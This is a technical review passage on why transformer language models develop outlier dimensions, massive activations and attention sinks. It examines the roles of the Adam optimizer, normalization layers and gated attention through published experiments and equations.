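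However, the result depended on the other changes. When the researchers kept the rotated optimizer but restored the ordinary softmax, kurtosis rose to 323. It was 188 with LayerNorm and 381 with a separate RMSNorm scale for each coordinate. Standard transformers have both an ordinary softmax and per-coordinate scales, so Adam can't be the only cause of their outliers. The softmax effect is mostly confined to the first token. In a longer run with the rotated optimizer and ordinary softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 at the others.

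### Does Adam need the standard axes?

Elhage and colleagues concluded that privileged axes are more a side effect of training than a requirement for it, since both of their rotated models trained as well as the baseline. Results from Maes and colleagues, however, suggest that the standard axes do help Adam. They ran Adam in a rotated version of the whole parameter space, which mixed every weight with weights from other layers. The training slowdown was 16% for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 96% for an image transformer, while a ResNet, an older kind of image network, was barely affected.

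The effect of the rotation depended on which weights it mixed. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Elhage and colleagues' rotations also mix weights only within one neuron's inputs or outputs, which may be why they saw no loss in performance. Maes and colleagues trained models faster than with the standard axes by using axes computed from each layer's gradient matrix and updated every 200 steps.

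Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) argue in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* that the standard axes suit Adam because the loss is especially smooth in them, if one measures a step by its largest entry instead of its ordinary length. Adam did much worse when they rotated the loss, whereas rotation provably cannot affect SGD. Maes and colleagues tested this smoothness assumption and two others against their own rotations, and found the smoothness assumption promising but incomplete. One of the others was a bound on the largest gradient entry. It fell from 0.883 to 0.015 under a global rotation, which should have helped Adam, but training slowed down.

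The penalty for switching to SGD also depends on the set-up, so the factor of 16 on TinyStories is not fixed. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter language model on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of different sizes. SGD did badly with large batches but came closer to Adam as they shrank, as it did in a billion-parameter model. But small batches are awkward for large developers because they leave less work to divide among processors at each step.

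The axes can also affect what a model learns. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied classification problems in which Adam normally finds a curved boundary between two classes that is better than the boundary gradient descent finds. After even a small rotation of the data, Adam could instead find a straight boundary that was further from the ideal than gradient descent's.

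### Gauge equivariance

Like rotating the residual stream, rotating an attention head's queries and keys together changes a transformer's weights but not its function. The head scores a pair of tokens by $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are its query and key matrices. Multiplying both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix leaves every score unchanged. Physicists call this redundancy a gauge freedom. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) calls an optimizer gauge-equivariant if two models that start from equivalent weights remain equivalent at every training step.

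Singh's theory covers any loss that depends on two matrices only through their product $UV^\top$. Replacing $U$ and $V$ by $UQ$ and $VQ$ changes nothing, and each gradient $G$ becomes $GQ$. A rule that uses only the current gradient is equivariant exactly when its update has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

for some matrix-valued function $H$. The form works because $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$, so $H$ doesn't change and the update simply picks up the same factor $Q$ as the gradient. Any rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry separately fails.

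Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and sign descent treat coordinates as special. Gradient descent does not, with or without momentum. Neither do Muon and Shampoo, which transform whole gradient matrices, or "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared number.

To see whether this affects the solution, Singh used nine optimizers to reconstruct a hidden 40 by 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, and all nine optimizers found one. The four equivariant methods came closer to the hidden matrix, with relative errors of 0.29 or less. The other five had errors of at least 0.42, and Adam's was 0.57. There were exceptions to this pattern. A sign-based method recovered the matrix almost exactly when its learning rate decayed over a longer run, and Shampoo did worse than Adam on most of the larger problems.

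Singh then moved gradually from Adam to scalar-Adam by changing only the denominator of the update to

$$(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)^{p}\,(\bar s+\varepsilon)^{1-p},$$

where $\bar s$ is the root-mean-square gradient over all entries of both matrices. At $p=1$ this is Adam, and at $p=0$ every entry shares one scale. As $p$ fell from 1 to 0, the error dropped steadily through 0.570, 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201.

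Lowering $p$ makes the result depend less on the axes, but it also makes the step sizes more equal. To separate the two effects, Singh tried sharing one scale within each row, which restores equivariance but still lets step sizes differ between rows. This gave an error of 0.461, closing only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes the rest of the gap to the unequal step sizes, which also make Adam fast. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps to fit the measurements.

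Another test kept the problem fixed and changed only the starting coordinates, using either a signed permutation or a general rotation. Both moved the initial weights about equally far. The permutation left Adam's final matrix unchanged up to rounding, but the rotation changed it by a third of its size. The rotation did not make the reconstruction systematically better or worse. This is expected, because the random starting weights have no preferred orientation, so no set of axes can be better on average.

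The transformer experiment used pairs of two-layer models learning addition modulo 47. One model in each pair started with its query and key matrices rotated in a way that didn't change the function it computed, and both were trained on the same data in the same order. As a control, Singh also made copies that differed by a tiny random perturbation. After one Adam step, the rotated pair's outputs differed by about 0.4%, roughly 10,000 times more than the control pair's.

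By the end of training, the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed between the two models by 56% of its typical size, averaged over heads, although their accuracy on held-out sums was nearly identical. Under SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs differed only by rounding error. Since rotating a head's axes doesn't change the product, the 56% gap is a real difference in how the two models compute their attention scores. An accurate description of one model's attention scores could therefore be wrong for the other.

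The experiment concerns axes inside attention heads and didn't measure outliers in the residual stream. The same is true of *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026), which builds a version of Adam that respects four symmetries of deep networks, including the rotation of attention heads but not of the residual stream. In a language model trained well past the point of fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this version and 5.88 with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. At least in that setting, respecting the symmetries didn't require giving up adaptive step sizes or performance.

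### How features reach the axes is still unexplained

Because Adam lacks equivariance, its result depends on the axes. This doesn't imply that features will align with them, and a single step suggests the opposite. The gradient $(3,1)$ is closer to the first axis than the second, but Adam's step $(1,1)$ is equally close to both. In many dimensions, the first step has entries close to $+1$ or $-1$. If the signs are balanced, its kurtosis is about 1, lower than the 3 of a random direction. It is unclear how thousands of such steps produce activations with a kurtosis above 100.

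Several accounts partly explain why Adam treats coordinates as special. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models acted on outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights larger total updates than the rest. But this doesn't explain why their updates were larger.

In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) proposes that Adam amplifies weak but consistent gradients. Momentum accumulates them, and the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients are mostly noise. In a 51-million-parameter model, most of the weights' movement over training lay along one direction. Individual gradients barely overlapped with that direction, but the updates summed over 200 steps clearly did. The direction combines millions of weights, though, and Xu doesn't connect it to particular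 coordinates of the residual stream.

Adam has a related effect on the embeddings. Under SGD, the updates to all the tokens' embedding vectors sum to zero. Adam divides each vector's update by its own scale, so the updates no longer cancel and the embeddings can drift together. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) identifies these separate scales as the root cause of the embeddings' uneven spread, and averages them over the vocabulary to fix it. A shift shared by every token would look much like an outlier dimension if it fell on one coordinate, but this explanation gives no reason to expect that it would.

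A full explanation would also have to account for the independent-rotations experiment, where outliers nearly vanished even with Adam. That result suggests feedback between layers. If a coordinate becomes slightly larger by chance, the blocks that share its axis may strengthen it further. This is a guess and doesn't follow from any of the theory above.

It is also unclear which features Adam aligns with coordinates. The experiments measure kurtosis, which mostly reflects the most extreme coordinates, so Adam may still leave ordinary features pointing in arbitrary directions. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't represent anything in the text, because the same ones are large whatever the input.

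## Normalization layers and outlier dimensions

Adam's dependence on the axes can make some coordinates differ from a random direction, but it doesn't explain why a few of them grow so large. Researchers suspected the normalization layers before they suspected the optimizer. In most models, these layers multiply each coordinate by its own learned number. Later experiments indicated that these learned numbers are mostly not the cause in models trained with Adam, but also gave new reasons to think that normalization itself may be.

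### Which parts of a norm depend on the axes

He and colleagues write the common norms as special cases of one formula:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \gamma\odot\frac{x-c\,\mu}{\sigma}+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-c\,\mu)^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors with one entry per coordinate, and $c$ is 1 if the norm subtracts the average and 0 if it doesn't.

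| Version | Settings | Axis-dependent parts |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | $c=1$, learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | subtracting $\mu$; multiplying by $\gamma$ |
| RMSNorm | $c=0$, learned $\gamma$, $\beta=0$ | multiplying by $\gamma$ |
| RMSNorm without learned scales | $c=0$, $\gamma=1$, $\beta=0$ | none |

When $c=0$, $\sigma$ depends only on the vector's length, so dividing by it affects all directions equally. Multiplying by $\gamma$ stretches the vector along the coordinate axes. A rotated copy of the model would have to stretch it along other directions, which $\gamma$ can't do. The shift $\beta$ doesn't cause this problem, because the rotated copy can use the rotated vector $R\beta$. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

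### Large scales in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) traced outlier dimensions to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in BERT, an older language model that fills in masked words. BERT is a post-norm model, meaning each layer ends with a LayerNorm whose output becomes the new residual stream, so a large $\gamma_j$ or $\beta_j$ can directly make coordinate $j$ of the stream large.

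The researchers looked for coordinates where both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ were at least three standard deviations from the layer's average, in at least half of the layers. The 12-layer BERT-base model had two, 308 and 381. Setting $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero at both coordinates in every layer changed only 48 numbers but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same at randomly chosen coordinates gave a loss of 2.31. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, zeroing the outlier coordinates raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

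The position of these numbers mattered as well as their size. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest scales anywhere in the model, together with the matching shifts, the loss reached only 2.74. Choosing the 24 largest shifts gave 3.42. The damage was worst when they removed the same coordinate from every layer. But BERT could learn to work without these coordinates. Disabling both before fine-tuning it on a task lowered its score by at most 2.9 points on any of the benchmarks, compared with up to 44 points when they were disabled afterwards.

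These deletions show that BERT relies on the coordinates, but not that LayerNorm caused them to form. GPT-2 is a counterexample to the simplest version of that idea, in which LayerNorm's learned scale writes the values directly into the residual stream. The scale can't do this in GPT-2, which is a pre-norm model, yet removing certain coordinates still did unusual damage. The effect was small, though, as removing the most damaging one only raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2.

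### Outliers without learned scales

He and colleagues tested whether outliers need the learned scales to form. They trained 130-million-parameter models on computer code with Adam, using LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned scales, and they tried placing the norm after the block as well as before it. Outliers appeared in every version. In the stream entering the second block, kurtosis was highest in the pre-norm model without learned scales, whose norms treat all axes the same.

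This agrees with the norm swap that Elhage et al. made in 2023, and it leaves division by $\sigma$ as the main remaining suspected cause. Researchers can't test this fairly just by deleting the norms, because models without them usually learn more slowly. He et al. first had to build a model without the usual norms that learns as fast as a standard one.

### The Outlier Protected block

Their design, the Outlier Protected block, replaces two useful side effects of pre-norm. The steps are as follows:

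1. Remove the norms at the entrance to the attention and MLP blocks.
2. Multiply each block's output by a number below 1 before adding it to the stream. Theory suggests a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. Pre-norm has a similar effect automatically, because the stream grows with depth while the blocks keep receiving inputs of fixed length, so later additions are relatively small.
3. Limit the attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so without a norm it grows with the square of the activations. Very large scores push all of a token's attention onto one other token, a failure known as entropy collapse, which makes training unstable. The usual remedy is QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys inside each attention head.
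4. Optionally, multiply the MLP's input by a constant $a$ so that the activation function receives numbers of a suitable size. ReLU doesn't need this, because scaling its input only scales its output by the same factor.

The full update is

$$\hat x = x + b_1\,\mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = \hat x + b_2\,\mathrm{MLP}(a\,\hat x),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the factors from the second step. The design still contains normalization, since QK-Norm remains, but nothing now rescales the vectors that the MLP and the attention values read.

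The new block matched LayerNorm models on a dataset of books. Its perplexity was 18.9 against 19.1 with 100 million parameters, and equal at 320 million (16.2) and 1.2 billion (13.9). Matching them required controlling the attention scores. Without that control, the 320-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 16.6, and training failed with a less numerically stable implementation of attention. Lowering the learning rate made training reliable but raised perplexity to 17.4.

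Outliers shrank considerably. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, kurtosis peaked at over 1,000 in one layer of the standard model and at around 20 in the new one. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis averaged over 600 across layers, while the new model's peak stayed under 10 at about the same loss. The 7-billion-parameter runs used only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so they don't show what happens in a full training run. Training at 1.2 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens gives better evidence, and the new model's kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout.

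Removing the norms may not account for most of the improvement, though. He et al. also converted the standard block into the new one step by step, in models with 130 million parameters. Each row below adds one change to the row above. Similarity is the root-mean-square cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens, and both columns show peak values during training, averaged over three seeds.

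| Change | Similarity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm with RMSNorm | 0.72 | 131.8 |
| Scale down block outputs | 0.47 | 46.4 |
| Add QK-Norm | 0.24 | 12.7 |
| Remove the norm before the MLP | 0.29 | 11.8 |
| Remove the norm before queries and keys | 0.27 | 6.4 |
| Remove the norm before values | 0.17 | 4.3 |

Kurtosis had already fallen by 90%, to 12.7, before any normalization layers were removed. It fell to 4.3 after the removal, but that drop of 8.4 is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds before the removal, which was 10.2. At this size, the two additions therefore account for most of the reduction.

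Another experiment gives cleaner evidence that normalization layers contribute to outlier dimensions. He et al. put one LayerNorm back into the 1.2-billion-parameter model, just before the unembedding. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before that LayerNorm but hardly changed in the earlier ones.

### Similar tokens and large coordinates

Why would division by a vector's length produce large coordinates? He and colleagues connect kurtosis to how similar the vectors of different tokens are. Let $X$ hold $n$ tokens as rows and $d$ coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. The matrix $G = X^\top X$ compares pairs of coordinates, and $S = XX^\top$ compares pairs of tokens. The squared entries of both matrices have the same sum, because

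$$\mathrm{Tr}(X^\top X X^\top X) = \mathrm{Tr}(XX^\top XX^\top).$$

The diagonal entries of $G$ are $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the root-mean-square size of coordinate $j$. Separating them from the rest gives

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j} G_{ij}^2 = \sum_{t,u} S_{tu}^2,$$

where Kurt is the moment ratio of the sizes $s_j$. If all tokens have equal length, the right side ranges from $nd^2$, when their vectors are at right angles, to $n^2d^2$, when they are identical. More similar tokens make the right side larger, so something on the left must grow too, and kurtosis is one of the two terms there.

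The argument is not rigorous from this point on, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because the off-diagonal term can account for the whole increase. Suppose, for example, that two tokens both have the vector $(\sqrt2, 0)$. The right side is 16, kurtosis is 2, and the kurtosis term contributes all 16. If both tokens instead have the vector $(1, 1)$, the right side is still 16, but kurtosis is 1 and each term contributes 8. The two cases differ only by a 45-degree rotation, so the identity can't explain why large values fall on single coordinates.

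The researchers proved that similarity raises expected kurtosis in a simplified setting, where the coordinates are independent and Gaussian and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. With many tokens, the expected kurtosis is about $1 + 2\rho^2$, which can't exceed 3, so the result falls far short of explaining values above 1,000.

In trained models, kurtosis and token similarity rose and fell together. The layer whose kurtosis passed 1,000 also had the most similar tokens, with an average similarity above 0.8, and both peaked at about the same time in training. He and colleagues emphasize the step from similarity to kurtosis, but the identity is stricter in the other direction. High kurtosis forces high similarity because the off-diagonal term can't be negative. With 2,048 coordinates and tokens of equal length, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires a root-mean-square similarity of at least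 0.7. The correlation would therefore appear even if the outliers came first and made the tokens similar.

### Why LayerNorm could seem both innocent and guilty

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could confidently rule out layer normalization as the source of the basis alignment they observed, while Bobby He and colleagues conclude that normalization matters a great deal. The claims concern different parts of the formula, so they don't necessarily conflict. The 2023 experiment removed the subtraction of the average and the separate scales but kept the division by $\sigma$, so it ruled out only the axis-dependent part of LayerNorm. The Outlier Protected block from the second paper also removes the division.

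Dividing by length can't favour any one coordinate over a diagonal direction, but it can affect how similar the tokens become. That similarity is the right side of the identity, which doesn't depend on rotation. The optimizer influences how the left side is split between kurtosis and the off-diagonal term. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that optimizers that work in rotated axes produced more similar tokens than Adam but lower kurtosis, because the off-diagonal term was almost as large as the right side.

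He and colleagues compared all four combinations of block and optimizer in models with 125 million parameters. With standard norms, average kurtosis was 61.4 under Adam and 5.1 under SOAP, which runs Adam in axes learned from the gradients. With the new block, it was 12.0 under Adam and 1.2 under SOAP. Changing either the block or the optimizer was enough to remove most of the kurtosis, so they attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm and a diagonal preconditioner such as Adam.

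This account fits their language models well, but image models less closely. In an 86-million-parameter image transformer, pre-norm kurtosis peaked at only about 20 and was lower than the new block's by the end of training.

### Later tests

Park and colleagues confirmed part of this account in models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon, although in the Muon run they still trained the embeddings with Adam. Kurtosis fell to 0.04 when they also used a single-scale norm and added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out large coordinates. That model still divides activations by their length before every block, so normalization doesn't produce outliers on its own.

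Park and colleagues' norm change removes the separate scales ($\gamma$), which He and colleagues found were not needed for outliers to appear. Park and colleagues cite that earlier work as evidence that RMSNorm without scales prevents outliers, but that version had the highest kurtosis. Both sets of results can still hold. Adam already makes the axes special, so removing $\gamma$ achieves little, but with an optimizer that doesn't, $\gamma$ may be the strongest axis-dependent part left. Kaul and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran Adam in rotated axes, where restoring the separate scales brought high kurtosis back.

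The additions to the residual stream also affect outliers. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) kept the norms but removed these additions, so that each block's output replaced its input. They argue that multiplying by a dense matrix averages over many coordinates and shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of about $d$, whereas adding the input back preserves its large values. Their proof assumes independent coordinates. In 24-layer models without the additions, activations stayed close to Gaussian, though the models performed slightly worse. This result also required orthogonal initial weights and an optimizer that treats each gradient as a matrix.

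### What the large coordinates do

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, propose that models use outlier dimensions to control the size of the other dimensions. A vector with 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100 has a root-mean-square size of 3.3, so RMSNorm without learned scales shrinks the small coordinates to 0.30. If the large coordinate doubles to 200, the small ones shrink to 0.16. A block can therefore shrink all the other coordinates by writing to one, but only if a norm follows.

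The learned scales support this explanation. In one of their models, coordinate 304 was large at nearly every token, and the norms multiplied it by as little as 0.004, while most other scales stayed near 1. The norms therefore used the coordinate to compute the vector's length and then shrank it to almost nothing.

Qiu and colleagues also gave models a direct way to rescale, by multiplying each normalized coordinate by a gate between 0 and 1 computed from the vector itself. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. The model still used Adam and normalization layers, so a model with both doesn't have to develop outliers of the usual size. Replacing the normalization layers with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 in a comparable model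 but raised the loss by 0.259, a much larger penalty than He and colleagues saw. Qiu and colleagues leave open why models need this rescaling.

If they are right, an auditor can say what such a coordinate does, even though it represents nothing in the text. Its size in the stream is also a poor guide to how strongly it reaches the next block. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large image model, reports that the model's final LayerNorm learned to shrink outlier dimensions substantially, and recommends applying this norm before using the final layer's features. In LLaMA-13B, by contrast, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found many more outlier coordinates after the first norm than before it, and traced them to the norm's learned scale, $\gamma$. An auditor who ranks coordinates by size can get a different list on each side of a norm.

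## Massive activations: how they form and what controls them

Massive activations are usually far more extreme than the values in outlier dimensions, but they occur at only a few tokens, while outlier dimensions are large at nearly every token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found at most four such values among about 40,000, all on coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

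The same model had ten outlier dimensions under the stricter rule of Dettmers and colleagues, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them. However, massive activations can occur in outlier dimensions. Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens.

### From the first layers to the last

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how massive activations arise in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The process starts with attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it regardless of the text that follows. In the early layers, these maps turn the token's vector towards a particular direction, $s$. Which token comes first hardly matters, since 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items develop massive activations in that position.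 Something similar happens to full stops and line breaks because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

The jump in size comes in the MLP block of the second layer. For a normalized input $h$, neuron $i$ computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are its rows in the block's two input matrices. The activation function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and at these tokens it acts nearly like the identity. Each neuron's output is then roughly a product of two dot products, and each output coordinate is a weighted sum of such products. For the affected coordinates, a single direction dominates the sum:

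$$y_k \approx a_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = a_k\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, $a_k$ is a large constant set by the weights, and $d$ is the squared length of $h$. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the formula averages $a_k$. A perfectly aligned input gives $d = 4{,}096$ times as much. The affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer, and links this to that layer's normalization and weights.

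The residual stream then carries the values forward. Most later blocks change these coordinates by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the values stay nearly constant through most of the network.

Normalization turns a token with massive activations into a vector that is almost constant across inputs. For example, if two coordinates are 2,600 and 1,500 and the other 4,094 have magnitude 0.2, the vector's length is about 3,000. RMSNorm rescales that length to 64, which shrinks the two large values to about 55 and 32 and the others to about 0.004. Almost none of the information about the token in those other coordinates reaches the next block.

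An attention head computes a token's key by multiplying this normalized vector by a matrix, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens. The token with the fixed key then receives most of the attention by default, which makes it an attention sink. Finally, the MLP block of layer 31 cancels the massive activations just before the output by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

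### Removing spikes and sinks separately

To find out which parts of this process are necessary, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, usually changing one setting at a time. They recorded the perplexity, the largest activation (the "spike") and the share of heads with an attention sink (the "sink ratio"). A head has a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average.

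| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm with QK norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Older MLP with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer as the MLP | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks in place of MLPs | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
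| Input-dependent gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich norm adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. The QK variant normalizes the block's input only for the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces the norms, so a large value on one coordinate can't shrink the others. All three changes cut the spike by at least 86%, but the attention sinks remained. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a model can learn to make a sink.

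The quadratic formula only partly explains the spikes. The product of two inputs in modern MLP blocks makes them grow efficiently, but it isn't the root cause. The older MLP, which uses the GELU activation function and has no such product, still produced a spike of 3,369. Models without any nonlinear MLP had spikes above 600, which built up gradually over many layers.

Gated attention removed spikes and sinks together. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so an ordinary head has no direct way to contribute nothing. It can come close by attending to a token whose value vector (what the head reads from that token) is very short. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, which has the shortest value vector. A gate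 lets a head switch off more simply, by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector. The fixed gates in the table can't respond to the text, and the sinks remained in models that used them.

The last row of the table suggests that a model can also have spikes with few sinks. This evidence is weaker because the sink ratio covers only the first 64 positions, which are exactly the positions left out of that model's training loss. The ratio could therefore miss sinks that matter later in a text.

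Several of these models match the baseline's perplexity with a small fraction of its spike. The table has no error bars, so sandwich norm's perplexity of 9.8 may not be a real improvement, but there is no sign that a model of this size needs massive activations to predict text well. Some ways of suppressing them do worsen prediction, however. Shrinking each head from 128 to 8 coordinates, with the number of heads unchanged, lowered the spike to 291 and the sink ratio to 4.1% but raised perplexity to 11.3.

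Qiu and colleagues found that suppressing large values raised the loss more in models with 2 billion parameters. When they capped the residual stream's values at 100 or less, training diverged, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss by 0.006. With gated attention, a cap of 10 raised it by only 0.003. Gates also reduced the increase in loss from DynamicTanh, from 0.259 to 0.084 with gated attention and to 0.018 with a further gate after each DynamicTanh layer. Without gates, the DynamicTanh model trained stably only at about a ninth of the baseline's learning rate. Differences in learning rate may explain why Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no increase in loss, since their baseline already used a lower rate than any that Qiu and colleagues tried. In both sets of experiments, suppressing the large values had little effect on the loss if the architecture gave the model another way to do what those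 values did.

Developers already release models of this kind. Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and its largest activation in Qiu and colleagues' test was 38.5. The attention in OpenAI's GPT-OSS includes learned sinks, and the model shows no massive activations either. Both models still have outlier dimensions, so removing massive activations doesn't remove those as well.

### What massive activations might be for

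Standard models reliably develop massive activations, even though models can do without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that they act as a bias, a constant that attention heads add to their outputs regardless of the text. Llama 2 7B depends on its four massive activations but makes almost no use of how they vary. Setting them to zero where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

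The collapse doesn't show that models need such a bias, because the later layers were trained with the values in place. A better test is to supply the bias directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value that belong to no token. The model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. GPT-OSS uses similar learned sinks, and their effect is consistent with this result at a much larger scale.

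Barbero and colleagues ask instead why sinks are useful. Over many layers, attention can mix the tokens' vectors until they are too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a first token that carries almost no information mixes very little. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the special token that starts each text. But Gemma was trained with that token, so removing it may disrupt more than mixing.

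The theory predicts more sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 models match this prediction. The share of heads that put more than 80% of their attention on the first token was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. The theory also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues confirmed this in models with 120 million parameters, which formed almost no sinks when trained on texts of 128 tokens.

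At 7 billion parameters, by contrast, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the sink ratio barely changed with maximum length, from 42% at 256 tokens to 46% at 4,096. The ratio fell sharply when they excluded early positions from the loss, and they conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. The two experiments differ in model size and in the amount of training (5 billion tokens against 100 billion), and the second has the problem with the 64-token measure. Neither experiment settles whether long texts cause sinks.

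The need to limit mixing explains attention sinks better than it explains massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* extends the explanation to both, arguing that they work together to prevent excessive mixing. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the cause of massive activations in training. Blocks receive normalized vectors, so a vector's length has little direct effect on what they compute, but it does affect the gradients that flow back through the normalization.

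The argument starts from how attention passes gradients back. If token $t$ gives token $s$ the attention weight $a_{ts}$, then the gradient for the value vector of $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient arriving at the head's output for token $t$. Suppose that every later token in a text of 2,048 tokens gives the first one 0.8 of its attention. The weights in the first token's sum then total about 1,640, while those of the other tokens average 0.2. If the gradients $g_t$ have a common component, it accumulates at the first token. In real models, the gradient there was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink.

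RMSNorm can reduce it. If $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the norm and $x$ is the input, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert,$$

where $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ is the largest learned scale and $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root-mean-square size of the coordinates. Doubling the token's vector halves the bound. On this account, massive activations develop because they protect the earlier layers from the concentrated gradient.

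If so, weakening the gradient by other means should make massive activations smaller without removing the sinks. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v,$$

where $C$ is a learned constant. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged. Sink tokens usually have short ones, so V-scale shrinks both the vector and the gradient that returns through it. In a 300-million-parameter model, the median gradient at the first token fell from 40.3 times the average of the other early tokens to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, and the first token's activations shrank considerably.

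V-scale also changes what the model computes, which could have caused the reduction. The researchers therefore trained another model that kept the original value vectors and used V-scale only when computing gradients. Its massive activations shrank in much the same way. This is the cleanest evidence for any of the accounts, because the intervention changes only the gradient that supposedly causes the large values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exclude other causes. It would also count against the theory if better measurements confirmed that a model can have large spikes but few sinks.

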